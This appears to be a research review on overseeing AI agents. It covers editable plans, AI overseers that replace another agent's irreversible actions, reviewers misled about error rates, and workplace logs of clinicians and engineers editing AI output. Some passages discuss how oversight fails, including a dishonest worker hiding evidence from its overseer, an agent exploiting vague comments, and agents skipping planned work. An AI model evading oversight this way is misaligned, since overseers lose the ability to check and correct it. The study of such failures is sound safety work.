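Sixteen developers each planned two new features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmarking program. One was a trash folder for restoring deleted bookmarks, and the other let users arrange the bookmarks in a list by hand. Half of the developers worked with Claude Code and half with Codex. Each used Waypoint for one feature and the agent's ordinary plan mode for the other, and the researchers varied the order. The developers stopped planning when they believed the agent could carry out the plan reliably on its own.

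Reviewing and revising took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 with plan mode. Both figures include the time the agent spent on revisions. The developers asked for 21 rounds of revision in each condition, so the difference isn't due to extra rounds.

Developers intervened 67 times in Waypoint and 32 times in plan mode. Because one chat message can contain several requests, the researchers split the interventions into separate items, which gave 83 for Waypoint and 54 for plan mode.

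| Purpose of the intervention | Waypoint | Plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for tests, acceptance criteria or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Ask a question | 17 | 11 |
| Correct or add required behavior | 15 | 7 |
| Ask for more detail | 8 | 3 |
| Approve part of the plan | 8 | 0 |
| Change the plan's presentation | 7 | 12 |
| Restrict how the agent builds the feature | 6 | 7 |
| Direct the agent or the session | 2 | 8 |

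With Waypoint, developers spent less effort on making the plan readable and more on what the software should do and how to check it. The format probably encouraged some of the requests for tests, since it showed every developer a list of acceptance criteria.

Developers made roughly twice as many corrections to required behavior with Waypoint as with plan mode, but they also spent roughly twice as long. They made about 0.29 interventions per minute with Waypoint and 0.41 with plan mode, so Waypoint may have helped mainly by keeping people at the task for longer. That would still be useful, but a company could also get more review time in other ways.

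The count of corrections also includes some interventions that added a new request rather than catching an error, such as a 30-day limit on how long bookmarks stay in the trash. The researchers planted no flaws in the plans, so they couldn't measure how many problems the developers missed. In seven of the 32 sessions, the developer accepted the plan with no coded interventions.

### From the plan to the code

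Agents then carried out all 32 accepted plans without human help. For comparison, agents also built the features 16 times with no plan. All 48 versions passed every test of the required features, so the tests can't show any benefit from Waypoint, or even from planning. The tests also left out much of the work, including everything the user sees on the screen. One plan-mode version passed even though the agent had skipped the planned web and mobile changes.

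For a finer measure, Felder and colleagues checked the code for 51 commitments, which were developers' requests that had made it into the accepted plan and concerned the software's behavior, construction or testing. The agents kept 31 of 33 commitments from Waypoint plans (94%) and 11 of 18 from plan mode (61%).

Most of this gap concerns checking rather than the software itself. Of the seven commitments that agents broke in plan mode, six involved planned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages, and one concerned the code's design. One developer, for example, had asked the agent to compare the final result with every requirement, and it never did. Both of the broken Waypoint commitments concerned the software. One agent left out the button for restoring bookmarks, and another set the sort order in a way that the plan had ruled out.

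Waypoint also gives the coding agent instructions to work through the acceptance criteria and record evidence for each. These instructions could explain much of the gap even if developers reviewed both kinds of plan equally well. They may also explain why agents wrote an average of 7.6 new tests with Waypoint and 3.3 with plan mode. The extra work raised the average coding time from 15.0 to 21.7 minutes and the cost from $3.29 to $4.15.

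### Better oversight or only more confidence

Developers trusted Waypoint more than plan mode, rating it 3.81 out of 5 on average compared with 3.25. They also felt more in control (4.13 compared with 3.25) and were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes (3.88 compared with 3.38). But their scores on a short comprehension quiz did not differ significantly between the two, and neither did their ratings of how well they could explain the plan to a colleague. When asked to choose, 15 of the 16 developers still said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do.

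The extra trust may have been justified. Waypoint plans contained more of the developers' own requirements and more ways to check the result, and agents kept more of those commitments. The quiz was also a weak test of oversight, because only one of its three questions was about the plan. The other two were about the structure of Karakeep's code. Felder and colleagues argue that people can responsibly approve a plan without understanding the whole program, as long as they can judge the plan's scope, assumptions and evidence.

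However, developers gave these ratings before the agent had written any code, and they never saw the result. The agent also labeled how well each assumption was supported, so a confident but mistaken agent could produce a plan that looked well researched. If Waypoint improves judgment, people should become less willing to approve seriously flawed plans. The experiment could not test this because nobody knew which plans were flawed.

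The results also cannot show which feature mattered, because Waypoint changed how the agent researched, wrote and carried out the plan, how the screen displayed it and how the developer responded. The ability to edit the text is unlikely to explain the results, because developers used it only twice.

### Plausible plans with known flaws

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) used plans with known flaws. They analyzed results from 248 people, recruited online, who worked with an assistant on six everyday tasks in a simulation. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than those in current agents. About half of the participants could add, delete, rewrite or split the steps of its plans, while the others had to use the plans as written. Separately, about half could approve each action as the assistant carried out the plan, give feedback or specify a different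 action. For the rest, the assistant carried out the plan on its own. Participants earned a small bonus for each good plan and each correct result.

Three of the plans were sound. The other three had these flaws:

- **Currency exchange:** the plan put two transactions in one step, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so it would skip the second.
- **Credit card payment:** the plan never looked up the full card number.
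- **TV repair:** the last step didn't match any of the assistant's tools.

The researchers scored every final plan from 1 to 5. The last two columns give the averages for the groups that could edit.

| Task | Original plan | After editing, automatic execution | After editing, supervised execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed) | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Credit card payment (flawed) | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
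| TV repair (flawed) | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Setting alarms (sound) | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Booking flights (sound) | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Planning a trip to Japan (sound) | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Editing improved only the currency plan. Nobody completed both transactions without editing, compared with 10% and 13% of people in the two groups that could edit. Editing made all three sound plans worse on average. In the alarm task, the share of correct results fell from 95% to 75% with automatic execution and from 89% to 82% with supervision. The actual harm may have been slightly greater, because the researchers excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans.

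The flaws were hard to see. The currency plan listed both transactions, and participants had to remember from the tutorial that each step produces only one action to notice the problem. Overseers face this difficulty in practice too, because someone who doesn't know how an agent turns a plan into actions can read every line and still miss a fault.

He and colleagues also asked whether people trusted each plan to give a correct result. Among those who couldn't edit, between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed plan and between 81% and 97% trusted each sound one, so people hardly distinguished between the two. Being able to edit didn't help. In all four groups, trust matched the quality of the plan about half the time, no better than chance. He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the flawed plans because the plans were clearly organized and covered most of what the task required.

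Supervising the actions helped in one case, the trip to Japan, where editing the plan could not because the plan was already sound. The assistant often chose an itinerary that broke the user's instructions. With automatic execution, 3% to 6% of participants got the right trip, compared with 22% to 23% of those who supervised. Across all six tasks, results were correct 54% of the time with no involvement, 53% with supervision only, 47% with editing only and 56% with both. These differences are too small to show that any of the four arrangements is better.

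### Editable steps in data analysis

In the third experiment, the researchers made sure that the AI was always wrong at first. Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, asked 18 experienced data analysts to complete six tasks with GPT-4 Turbo. Each used three interfaces, with two tasks on each:

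- **Conversational**, the baseline, solved the whole task at once, and the analyst asked for changes by chat.
- **Phasewise** first showed the AI's assumptions about the data, then a plan, then the code. The analyst could edit all three.
- **Stepwise** divided the task into small steps, each with its own editable assumptions and code.

One task was to list the five highest-rated products by Nivea. Without help, the AI overlooked products sold under Nivea's sub-brands and didn't clean up the column of ratings. The researchers had altered some of the data to create such problems. The AI failed in all ten trial runs of each task on each interface.

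The analysts knew that finding the mistakes was their job. When they declared a task finished, a researcher checked the answer and gave a hint if a problem remained. Analysts received a hint 13 times with Conversational, 10 times with Phasewise and 8 times with Stepwise. The trend favors editable steps, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Failures showed the opposite trend. Analysts failed to finish one task correctly within 15 minutes with Conversational, two with Phasewise and four with Stepwise. The time they took didn't differ significantly.

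The analysts nevertheless felt significantly more in control with the two editable interfaces, and found it easier to check the AI's work and fix its mistakes. Their comments suggest that editing can make people more or less careful. One said that being able to edit the assumptions made them more critical, whereas with Conversational they would "just go with it". Another felt less need to check the final answer after inspecting each step.

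These interfaces also differed in several ways at once. Unlike Conversational, Phasewise and Stepwise let analysts edit the code and ask side questions about the data. One analyst spotted a problem through the statistics Phasewise displayed for each column, which included a genre labeled "Unknown", and used editing only to fix it.

### Agreements and conflicts

In both Waypoint and the data analysis experiment, people felt more in control, but there was no clear evidence that they caught more errors. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with spreadsheets. Its 24 participants used two versions of an agent, one that asked questions and wrote an editable plan before starting, and one that started immediately. They rated the planning version higher for creativity and collaboration, but the finished spreadsheets did not differ notably. According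 to He and colleagues, people can also edit plans and still trust bad ones as readily as good ones. People's satisfaction with an editing tool is therefore not good evidence that it makes an agent safer.

The experiments conflict on confidence and effort. Waypoint made people more confident and did not significantly change how demanding they found the work. In the plan-then-execute experiment, people who could edit were less confident in the plans and reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration. This may be because the experiments used different comparison groups. Developers in the Waypoint study had to review a plan in both conditions, and Waypoint made that job easier. The plan-then-execute experiment compared people who had to review a plan with people who had nothing to do at that stage.

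The two studies also seem to conflict on whether people damage good plans. In the plan-then-execute experiment, He and colleagues saw clear damage, whereas every Waypoint plan led to software that passed the tests. But agents with no plan passed too, so the tests probably couldn't have detected a slightly worse plan. The results may also differ because Waypoint's participants were developers working with much stronger models. Another possible reason is that participants' mistakes in the plan-then-execute experiment went straight into the plan, while in Waypoint the agent made nearly all the changes and could keep the rest of the plan consistent. No experiment has yet separated these explanations.

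### Comments in place of edits

Any benefit from Waypoint's editable plans came mostly through comments attached to a passage, which made up 56 of the 67 interventions. Of the other 11, eight changed the acceptance criteria, two edited the text and one asked for a change throughout the plan.

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a user can change a plan. When the user edits the plan directly, the software applies the change exactly, without using a model. When the user selects part of the plan and comments on it, a model rewrites that part and the software leaves the rest unchanged. When the user comments on the plan as a whole, the model may rewrite all of it.

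Suppose a plan for the discount campaign sets the offer at 30 days in one step and schedules a reminder for day 28 in another. If the overseer changes 30 to 45 directly, the reminder goes out more than two weeks early. A comment on the first step has the same problem in this prototype, because the model receives only the selected part and its connections to the rest. In Waypoint, the agent incorporates each comment into the whole plan, so it could move the reminder too. The overseer then has to check the new version, which a direct edit would not require.

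Waypoint's agents reliably acted on comments. Of the 83 separate items, the accepted plans reflected 73, and the agents answered eight more that required no change to the plan. The other two were about the session, not the plan. But in plan mode, agents also ignored only two of the 54 items, so attaching comments to passages did little to make agents act on comments more often. The main benefit was convenience. One developer was glad not to have to copy the relevant passage into the chat.

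Developers also used comments in Waypoint to do things that an edit can't, asking 17 questions and explicitly approving part of a plan eight times.

People sometimes prefer making a change themselves to commenting. In the plan-then-execute experiment, participants who supervised the assistant specified an action themselves 445 times and gave feedback 254 times. Filling in a few fields for one action is much easier than rewriting part of a plan for an unfamiliar program. The analysts studied by Kazemitabaar and colleagues likewise preferred to edit code directly for small changes, such as a different threshold. Some preferred to ask the AI when they hadn't written the code or wanted the change to fit the rest of it. Many combined the two approaches by selecting a line and describing the change they wanted.

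A comment can supply much of the same training data as an edit. The plans before and after the agent's revision form a preference pair, and the comment may also record the reason for the change. However, the agent wrote the preferred version and the overseer only accepted it, so the pair may include changes the overseer never noticed. None of these experiments trained a model on the results.

A comment is a poor substitute for an edit when the overseer needs a guarantee. If the overseer cuts the recipients in the tool call from 240 to 60, the software sends 60 emails, but if they write "only customers who haven't ordered for a year", the agent decides who qualifies. An agent that shares the overseer's goals will usually interpret this sensibly, but one with different goals regains some of the control over the proposal that it lost when the overseer gained the right to edit.

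## Tests of AI overseers that check or replace another model's work

In a simulation, researchers can return an AI agent to the moment before a decision and see how a different decision would have turned out, which they can't do with a doctor. They can therefore compare an overseer's change with the agent's own choice in the same situation. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) is a benchmark built on this idea, in which one model may replace a single action taken by another.

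The simulation models an online retailer's back office. An agent, called the worker, has 15 basic tools for dealing with late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. It can't undo five kinds of action: refunding a customer, canceling an order, sending an email, adjusting the inventory, and declaring the task complete. At the end, a program compares the shop's records with the correct ones, to the cent, and passes or fails the whole run.

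### Replaying the same moment

Canale and Soulis score a replacement as follows:

1. They restart the simulation and repeat the worker's recorded actions up to the chosen step, checking that every result matches the original run.
2. They execute the overseer's replacement instead of the worker's next action, and show the worker the result.
3. The same worker continues alone to the end. They run this part five times, because the worker doesn't always act the same way.
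4. They do the same again with the worker's own action in place of the replacement.
5. They subtract the second success rate from the first. The difference is called causal repair.

A high success rate after a replacement can overstate how much the replacement helped. Suppose the worker succeeds in four of the five runs after a replacement. If it also succeeds in three of five after repeating its own action, the replacement added only 20 percentage points, and the other 60 came from having a second try. If its own action never leads to success, the replacement added all 80.

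Second tries help often enough for this to matter. When Canale and Soulis picked steps at random and replayed the worker's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded without any correction. After the subtraction, the score was −0.6, close to the expected zero. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Repair or Resample?*, where they reran 536 failed tasks from the start, up to three times each. Reruns with no diagnosis fixed 6.9% of the failures, and reruns guided by self-reflection or a critic did no better. Returning to one suspicious step and correcting the agent there fixed 20.2%.

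### Live oversight of 87 runs

In the live test, each overseer followed 87 recorded runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. It didn't know which were which. Before every irreversible action, about 17 times per run, the overseer saw the run so far and either let the action proceed or replaced it with a different one. It could intervene only once per run and couldn't send the worker any instructions. Canale and Soulis deducted 5 points for each intervention to account for the interruption.

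| Overseer | Net score | Causal repair on failing runs | Interventions in 62 failing runs | False alarms in 25 good runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +29.1 | +45.5 | 59 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +27.5 | +43.5 | 62 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +21.7 | +35.5 | 61 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +19.7 | +32.9 | 62 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +18.1 | +30.6 | 62 | 3 |

The net score is an average over all 87 runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained an average of 45.5 points on the 62 failing runs and 0.8 on the 25 good ones, and lost 5 points for each of its 61 interventions, so its score is (62 × 45.5 + 25 × 0.8 − 61 × 5) / 87 = 29.1. The gap between the top two overseers is small enough to be due to chance.

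All five intervened in nearly every failing run and left most of the good ones alone. They differed mainly in what they did and when, and even the best raised the success rate on failing runs by less than half. They were evidently better at noticing problems than at fixing them. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) found the same with older models that debated or reviewed answers to hard questions. When a model changed an answer, the new one was wrong between 53% and 94% of the time, depending on the model and the test.

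DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had also been the worker in 41 of the 62 failing runs. It acted without extended reasoning as a worker but wrote about 8,700 tokens before each decision as an overseer. Some of the benefit may therefore come from extra thinking before an irreversible step, and a developer could also get that part of the benefit by having the agent think longer.

In a separate test, 13 models read the complete record of each failing run, knew that it had failed, and could replace any one action. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 on this test and +30.6 in the live test on the same 62 runs, a difference of 14.5 points when calculated from the unrounded scores. Three other models that took both tests showed no reliable difference.

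Sol's live interventions came early, and 81% of them made the worker read something, such as a policy or an order, instead of correcting the pending action. The share was between 41% and 48% for the other overseers. Sol could intervene only once, so it could not correct a worker that read the right policy and then miscalculated the refund. An overseer that could intervene repeatedly might lose much less by having the worker read a document first.

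### One email and one refund

In one late-delivery task, the worker had to calculate what a customer was owed, pay it and confirm it by email. It issued a series of refunds, the last for €2.66, then sent the email and declared the task complete. The run failed, and the checking program recorded only one fault, a missing or incomplete email.

Seven of the 13 models that reviewed the failed run replaced the worker's email with a better one. The worker succeeded in all five attempts with the better email and in one of five with its own, so the causal repair was +80 percentage points.

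Gemini 3.8 Flash, the overseer, went back one step further and raised the worker's €2.66 refund to €12.26. The worker then failed all five times. When the worker repeated its own €2.66 refund and continued from there, it succeeded three times out of five, so the replacement scored −60. The original amount was evidently right, since the checking program had not flagged it. The overseer had introduced a new error, and none of the worker's tools could take the money back.

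If the overseer had only blocked the refund instead of replacing it, the agent could have proposed it again. This is the particular risk of a counterproposal, as in the off-switch example, where a mistaken replacement did more damage than a mistaken shutdown. The model that wrongly replaced the refund was also the best live overseer, so a good average score doesn't rule out such errors.

An agent can also resist a bad rejection. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had AI reviewers accept or reject solutions to 100 olympiad mathematics problems, with a written critique for each rejection. When the model that had solved the problems reviewed its own work, it wrongly rejected 18 of its 52 correct answers. It then kept 15 of them and changed the other three, all of which became wrong. If the reviewer had been able to replace answers directly,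 the model would have had no chance to keep those 15. The choice of reviewer also matters. A reviewer from a different model family wrongly rejected only one correct answer and raised the number of correct answers from 52 to 64 without causing any correct answer to become wrong.

Canale and Soulis probably understate how often overseers introduce errors. Most of their runs were almost certain to fail, and a failed run gets the same score whether it contains one wrong refund or two. Errors would show up mainly in the good runs, where the five overseers intervened only 17 times in total. Those interventions did no measurable harm, mostly because the worker could still complete the task afterwards.

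### Blocking without replacing

Every intervention in the benchmark replaces an action, so there is no direct comparison with overseers that can only block. The late-delivery case allows a rough one. Replaying the €2.66 refund made the worker write its email again, much as it would have if the overseer had only rejected the email. This succeeded in three of five runs, compared with five of five when the overseer wrote the email. With so few runs, the difference could be chance.

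Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested what coding agents do when told only that something is wrong. They gave the agents chains of 20 requests and checked the results with hidden tests. When agents were told only that verification had failed, they fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes. When they were also told which test had failed, they fixed between a quarter and a half. Reporting every failure without naming the test raised the share of chains completed from 51% to 59%, but agents also broke working code in more chains. AI reviewers that had to accept or reject finished code were right only 53% of the time, so the hidden tests were far more reliable than a model overseer would have been.

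Telling agents why an action was blocked helped less in *LEANGUARD* (2026), which blocks tool calls that break formal rules. Agents recovered from 9.1% of blocked actions when they got a reason and 5.5% when they didn't. Their overall success rate rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance.

Even making an agent try again can do harm. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when an agent would fail. Given one failing and one successful case, it rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When the model predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or added a warning. On a set of research questions, undoing actions cut one agent's success rate from 64% to 38%. Nearly all the damage on these questions came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent would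 have succeeded immediately if left alone.

They describe a trade-off with the same form as LookOut's choice between acting and doing nothing. If p is the agent's failure rate without oversight, r the share of failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures, the success rate changes by p × r − (1 − p) × d. Intervention helps only if p is greater than d / (r + d). In a pilot on simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the threshold was about 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. For an agent that failed half the time, it predicts a loss of 22 points.

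In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison of stopping an agent and replacing it. They returned an agent to the same point in a household task and tried letting it continue, handing the task to an expert program, and ending the task. Among the points where failure looked most likely, handing over was best in 46% and ending the task was best in 48%. An overseer therefore can't choose between the two based only on a high risk of failure.

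Zhang and colleagues then trained one controller on the results of these interventions and compared it with another that acted on predicted failure. Both could hand a task over to GPT-5.4. The controller trained on intervention results handed over less often (35% of tasks compared with 48%) and succeeded more often (45% compared with 37%). They can't say how much of this gain came from stopping at better times and how much from better handovers. Ending a whole task is also more drastic than rejecting one action.

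It is also unclear whether the results of Canale and Soulis extend to stronger or dishonest agents. Their workers were small models that made honest mistakes in one simulated business. When they tried to collect failures from a stronger worker, 210 attempts produced none stable enough to use. A dishonest worker might hide the evidence an overseer needs to catch a wrong refund, or make the same refund again after the overseer's one intervention.

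### How closely an AI reviewer checks a draft

An overseer can correct only the errors it looks for. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested this with short financial briefs, each giving nine figures from three companies' official filings. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote the drafts, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed and corrected the drafts, using a tool that showed one line of a filing at a time.

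With no lookups, the reviewer caught none of the planted errors. It caught 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine, enough to check every figure.

In the next experiment the reviewer chose how many lookups to make. Its instructions told it to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each uncaught error as 10 hours lost. Checking all nine figures took 27 minutes, which is worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error. The reviewer followed this arithmetic closely. When Lijo truthfully gave the error rate as 2%, it checked nothing in about three quarters of its reviews, and at rates of 10% and above it checked all nine figures.

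Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of drafts contained an error when the true figure was 30%. The reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief than when it knew the true figure, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew. By the time values in its instructions, it saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of later trouble. Adding a warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

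Lijo's reviewer could consult the original source, unlike the physicians who missed planted errors in patient messages. It corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it. In a separate test of 20 drafts without errors, it changed none. Replacing a figure with one from an official filing is much safer than working out a refund from a complicated policy. The experiment covers only one reviewer model, planted errors, and costs stated in the instructions.

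Sporring's warning that a record of edits can hide missed errors applies here too, and the effect could compound. The misinformed reviewer corrected only three of the 12 drafts that contained an error. If the true error rate had been 10% and the reviewer had again caught a quarter of the errors, the recorded rate would have been 2.5%, giving the next reviewer a reason to check nothing.

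## Records from hospitals, supply chains and software teams

Unlike researchers who plant errors, employers rarely know whether someone who edits AI proposals at work has missed one. But employers' logs cover thousands of decisions with real consequences, and they show how people use the right to edit outside experiments.

### Drafts that clinicians rarely keep

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) covers 100 clinicians in 14 specialties at a Dutch academic hospital over 16 weeks in 2024. GPT-4 drafted a reply to each patient's message, and the clinician could start from the draft or from a blank page. Clinicians started from the draft for 529 of the 919 replies (58%).

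Far fewer replies kept much of the draft. The researchers counted a draft as used if it scored at least 10% on BLEU-1, a measure of matching words. Only 227 replies, about a quarter of the total, met that standard. A second measure, ROUGE-1, gives the share of the draft's words that reappear in the reply. Its median was 86% for the 227 replies, 16% for replies that started blank, and 58% for those that started from the draft but fell below the cutoff. Many clinicians in that last group probably kept more of the draft than the cutoff suggests.

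American hospitals report similar or lower use. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers several live pilots in which clinicians used about 12%, 17.5% and 20% of drafts. The rate in one of these pilots reached 35.8% in a follow-up that added nurses, but clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found low use and a near-universal need for edits.

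Clinicians answering real patients evidently change or discard most drafts, whereas in the planted-error experiment with primary care physicians, more than a third sent each dangerous draft unedited. That doesn't prove the clinicians answering real patients catch more errors, because they may reject one draft for being too long or too cheerful and overlook a medical mistake in the next.

Use also depends on the kind of work. In the Dutch hospital, oncologists started from the draft 21% of the time and neurologists 95%, although the model had the same instructions for every specialty. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 professionals at a New York health system and reported overall use of 19.4%. Use rose from 12% to 20% after the system's staff refined the instructions. Physicians preferred shorter drafts, while support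 staff preferred more empathetic ones.

The New York system also drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. Those unused drafts don't show whether the drafts were good, since a message like "thank you, doctor" may not need a reply. A developer who counted all unused drafts as rejections would train the model on a lot of incorrect negative feedback.

### Whether editing saves time

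The Dutch researchers used the hospital's audit logs to time each reply. The table gives medians, so the times for the two stages don't add up to the total.

| How the clinician replied | Replies | Seconds before starting | Seconds writing | Total seconds | Words sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 390 | 34 | 88 | 157 | 34 |
| From the draft, keeping little | 302 | 54 | 100 | 171 | 37 |
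| From the draft, keeping 10% or more | 227 | 53 | 74 | 153 | 54 |

Clinicians who kept the draft wrote faster but spent longer reading first, so their total time was almost the same as that of clinicians who started from a blank page. Their replies were longer, but whether this helped patients is unknown.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to either method, because clinicians chose how to reply. They may have kept drafts mostly for easy questions, which they could have answered quickly anyway. One trial in Hu and colleagues' review partly avoids this problem because some physicians got access to drafts earlier than others. Access increased reading time and reply length but didn't change the time spent replying. In another pilot, drafts saved no time, yet clinicians reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion. Editing may be less tiring than writing even when it takes as long.

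The opposite complaint is that editing a draft can take longer than writing a new one. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 2026 analysis of 146,000 conversations between primary care physicians and 10,105 patients. The researchers compared AI replies with clinicians' replies and found that the AI's were often too long, failed to ask follow-up questions, or included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. When a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea, the AI suggested that the medication might require a change in diet, while her physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

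The Dartmouth researchers measured how much text physicians would have to change but not how long the changes took, which they plan to study later. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, estimates that editing 75% of a message may take longer than writing it from scratch, and that drafts won't help substantially until physicians edit less than 30%. The Dutch times are compatible with this, since clinicians who discarded most of the draft took 171 seconds, slightly longer than those who started from a blank reply. However, Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues describe the total times as similar across groups.

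The Dartmouth team also used a version of direct preference optimization (DPO) to train models on examples that combined physicians' and AI replies. Adapting a model to an individual physician's style improved accuracy by 33% and reduced editing by 26%, according to the team's own measuring tool. The team hasn't yet tested whether physicians work faster with the trained models.

### Adjustments that planners can check against sales

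In a supply chain, a program forecasts next month's demand for a product, a planner adjusts the forecast, and recorded sales later show which figure was closer. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. On average, planners' adjustments improved accuracy at three of the companies but not at the fourth, a retailer.

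Larger adjustments tended to improve forecasts more, while small ones often made them worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and planners more often made them in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues see this as a bias toward optimism.

An adjustment improves a forecast only if the outcome lies past the midpoint between the old figure and the new one. If a planner raises a forecast from 1,000 units to 1,200, demand has to exceed 1,100 for the change to help. If demand is 1,050, the planner was right about the direction, but the change has increased the error from 50 units to 150. Small changes may not be worth the time they take, since raising the forecast from 1,000 to 1,020 can reduce the error by at most 20 units.

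Large adjustments probably did better because planners had a reason for them, such as a canceled promotion or the loss of a major customer. Participants in the laboratory experiments on forecasts had no such knowledge. A cap on the size of adjustments prevented harm in the laboratory, but in these supply chains it would have blocked the most useful adjustments and let the least useful ones through. A minimum size might have worked better there than a maximum.

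The size of an adjustment alone is not a reliable guide to its accuracy either. *Evaluating Human Behaviour in Response to AI Recommendations for Judgemental Forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) studied planners at a grocery retailer who adjusted forecasts from a machine-learning system. Large upward adjustments were common but often inaccurate, while large downward ones were rarer and generally more accurate. Fildes and colleagues had found the same bias with older forecasting programs.

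Every forecast can be checked against an outcome, even if planners left it unchanged, so a company can count both harmful edits and missed errors. It can also train a model only on the adjustments that helped, or first correct for the planners' optimism, as Fildes and colleagues did with statistical models. Hospitals and software teams seldom have such a clear outcome to compare with.

### Approved plans at Atlassian

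Atlassian, which makes project-management software, built a coding agent called HULA for its own engineers. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) reports on its first two months of wider use. An engineer picks a work item, such as a bug to fix, and HULA lists the files to change and writes a plan for each. The engineer can edit the list and the plans directly, or give HULA instructions for writing new ones. HULA writes code only after the engineer approves. The engineer can then open a pull request, which asks colleagues to review the code and merge it into the product.

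| Stage | Work items | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer asks for a plan | 663 | |
| HULA produces a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approves the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produces code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer opens a pull request | 95 | 25% |
| Colleagues merge it | 56 | 59% |

Engineers approved 82% of the plans but opened pull requests for only a quarter of the resulting code. Overall, 8% of the work items ended in merged code. A later Atlassian post, *Introducing HULA*, puts the total at about 900 merged pull requests.

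The approval rate probably overstates how good the plans were. In a survey of 109 HULA users, 41% agreed that the planned changes matched the description of the work, and 36% agreed that the changes matched what they would have done themselves. In an earlier test without human help, HULA picked exactly the right files for only 15% of 369 completed work items. Engineers may have chosen easier items in real use, or corrected the plans before approving them.

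Approving a plan was also the only way to see the code. An engineer who doubted a plan could approve it, look at the result and discard it, losing little more than the time spent waiting. Five of the ten practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed before building Waypoint had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. At Atlassian, some engineers complained that it was hard to go back and change an earlier stage, which suggests that they noticed problems with the plan only after reading the code.

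Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted approvals, pull requests and merges, but not how often engineers changed a plan. An engineer could have completely rewritten an approved plan or barely read it.

### How developers divide their attention

Interviews can fill in part of what the logs omit. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All 17 used coding agents for their jobs at least weekly, and 12 were at Microsoft, where the researchers also work.

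The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed actions the agent must never take, and divided large tasks into pieces small enough to check. They also revised plans with the agent. When one developer couldn't convey the desired approach to the agent, they made a counterproposal by writing the central piece of code themselves and telling the agent to build the routine parts around it.

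Few developers watched the agent while it worked, perhaps because they gave it small tasks, which it finished quickly. Correcting an agent midway was also unreliable. One developer found that a redirected agent didn't get back on track, so they stopped it, rewrote the request and started again.

Most of the checking came afterwards, and developers used several shortcuts:

- They judged the work by its plan, on the assumption that the agent had followed it.
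- They read the test results in place of the code.
- They skimmed the code, or the agent's summary of its changes, for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they knew too little about a programming language or library to judge.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations, because nobody can read everything a fast agent writes. But the shortcuts are not equally safe. Reading the plan is a poor substitute for reading the code if the agent departs from the plan, and Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of almost 17,000 agent runs in which agents often did. Tests catch only the problems someone thought to test for. Developers also checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

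The interviews also show an advantage of editing code directly over asking the agent for changes. When developers asked the agent to fix one thing, they felt they had to review all the code again, since the agent might have changed something else. Fixing the line by hand avoids that second review, but these developers had not written the code, so even a small fix could be slow. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size.

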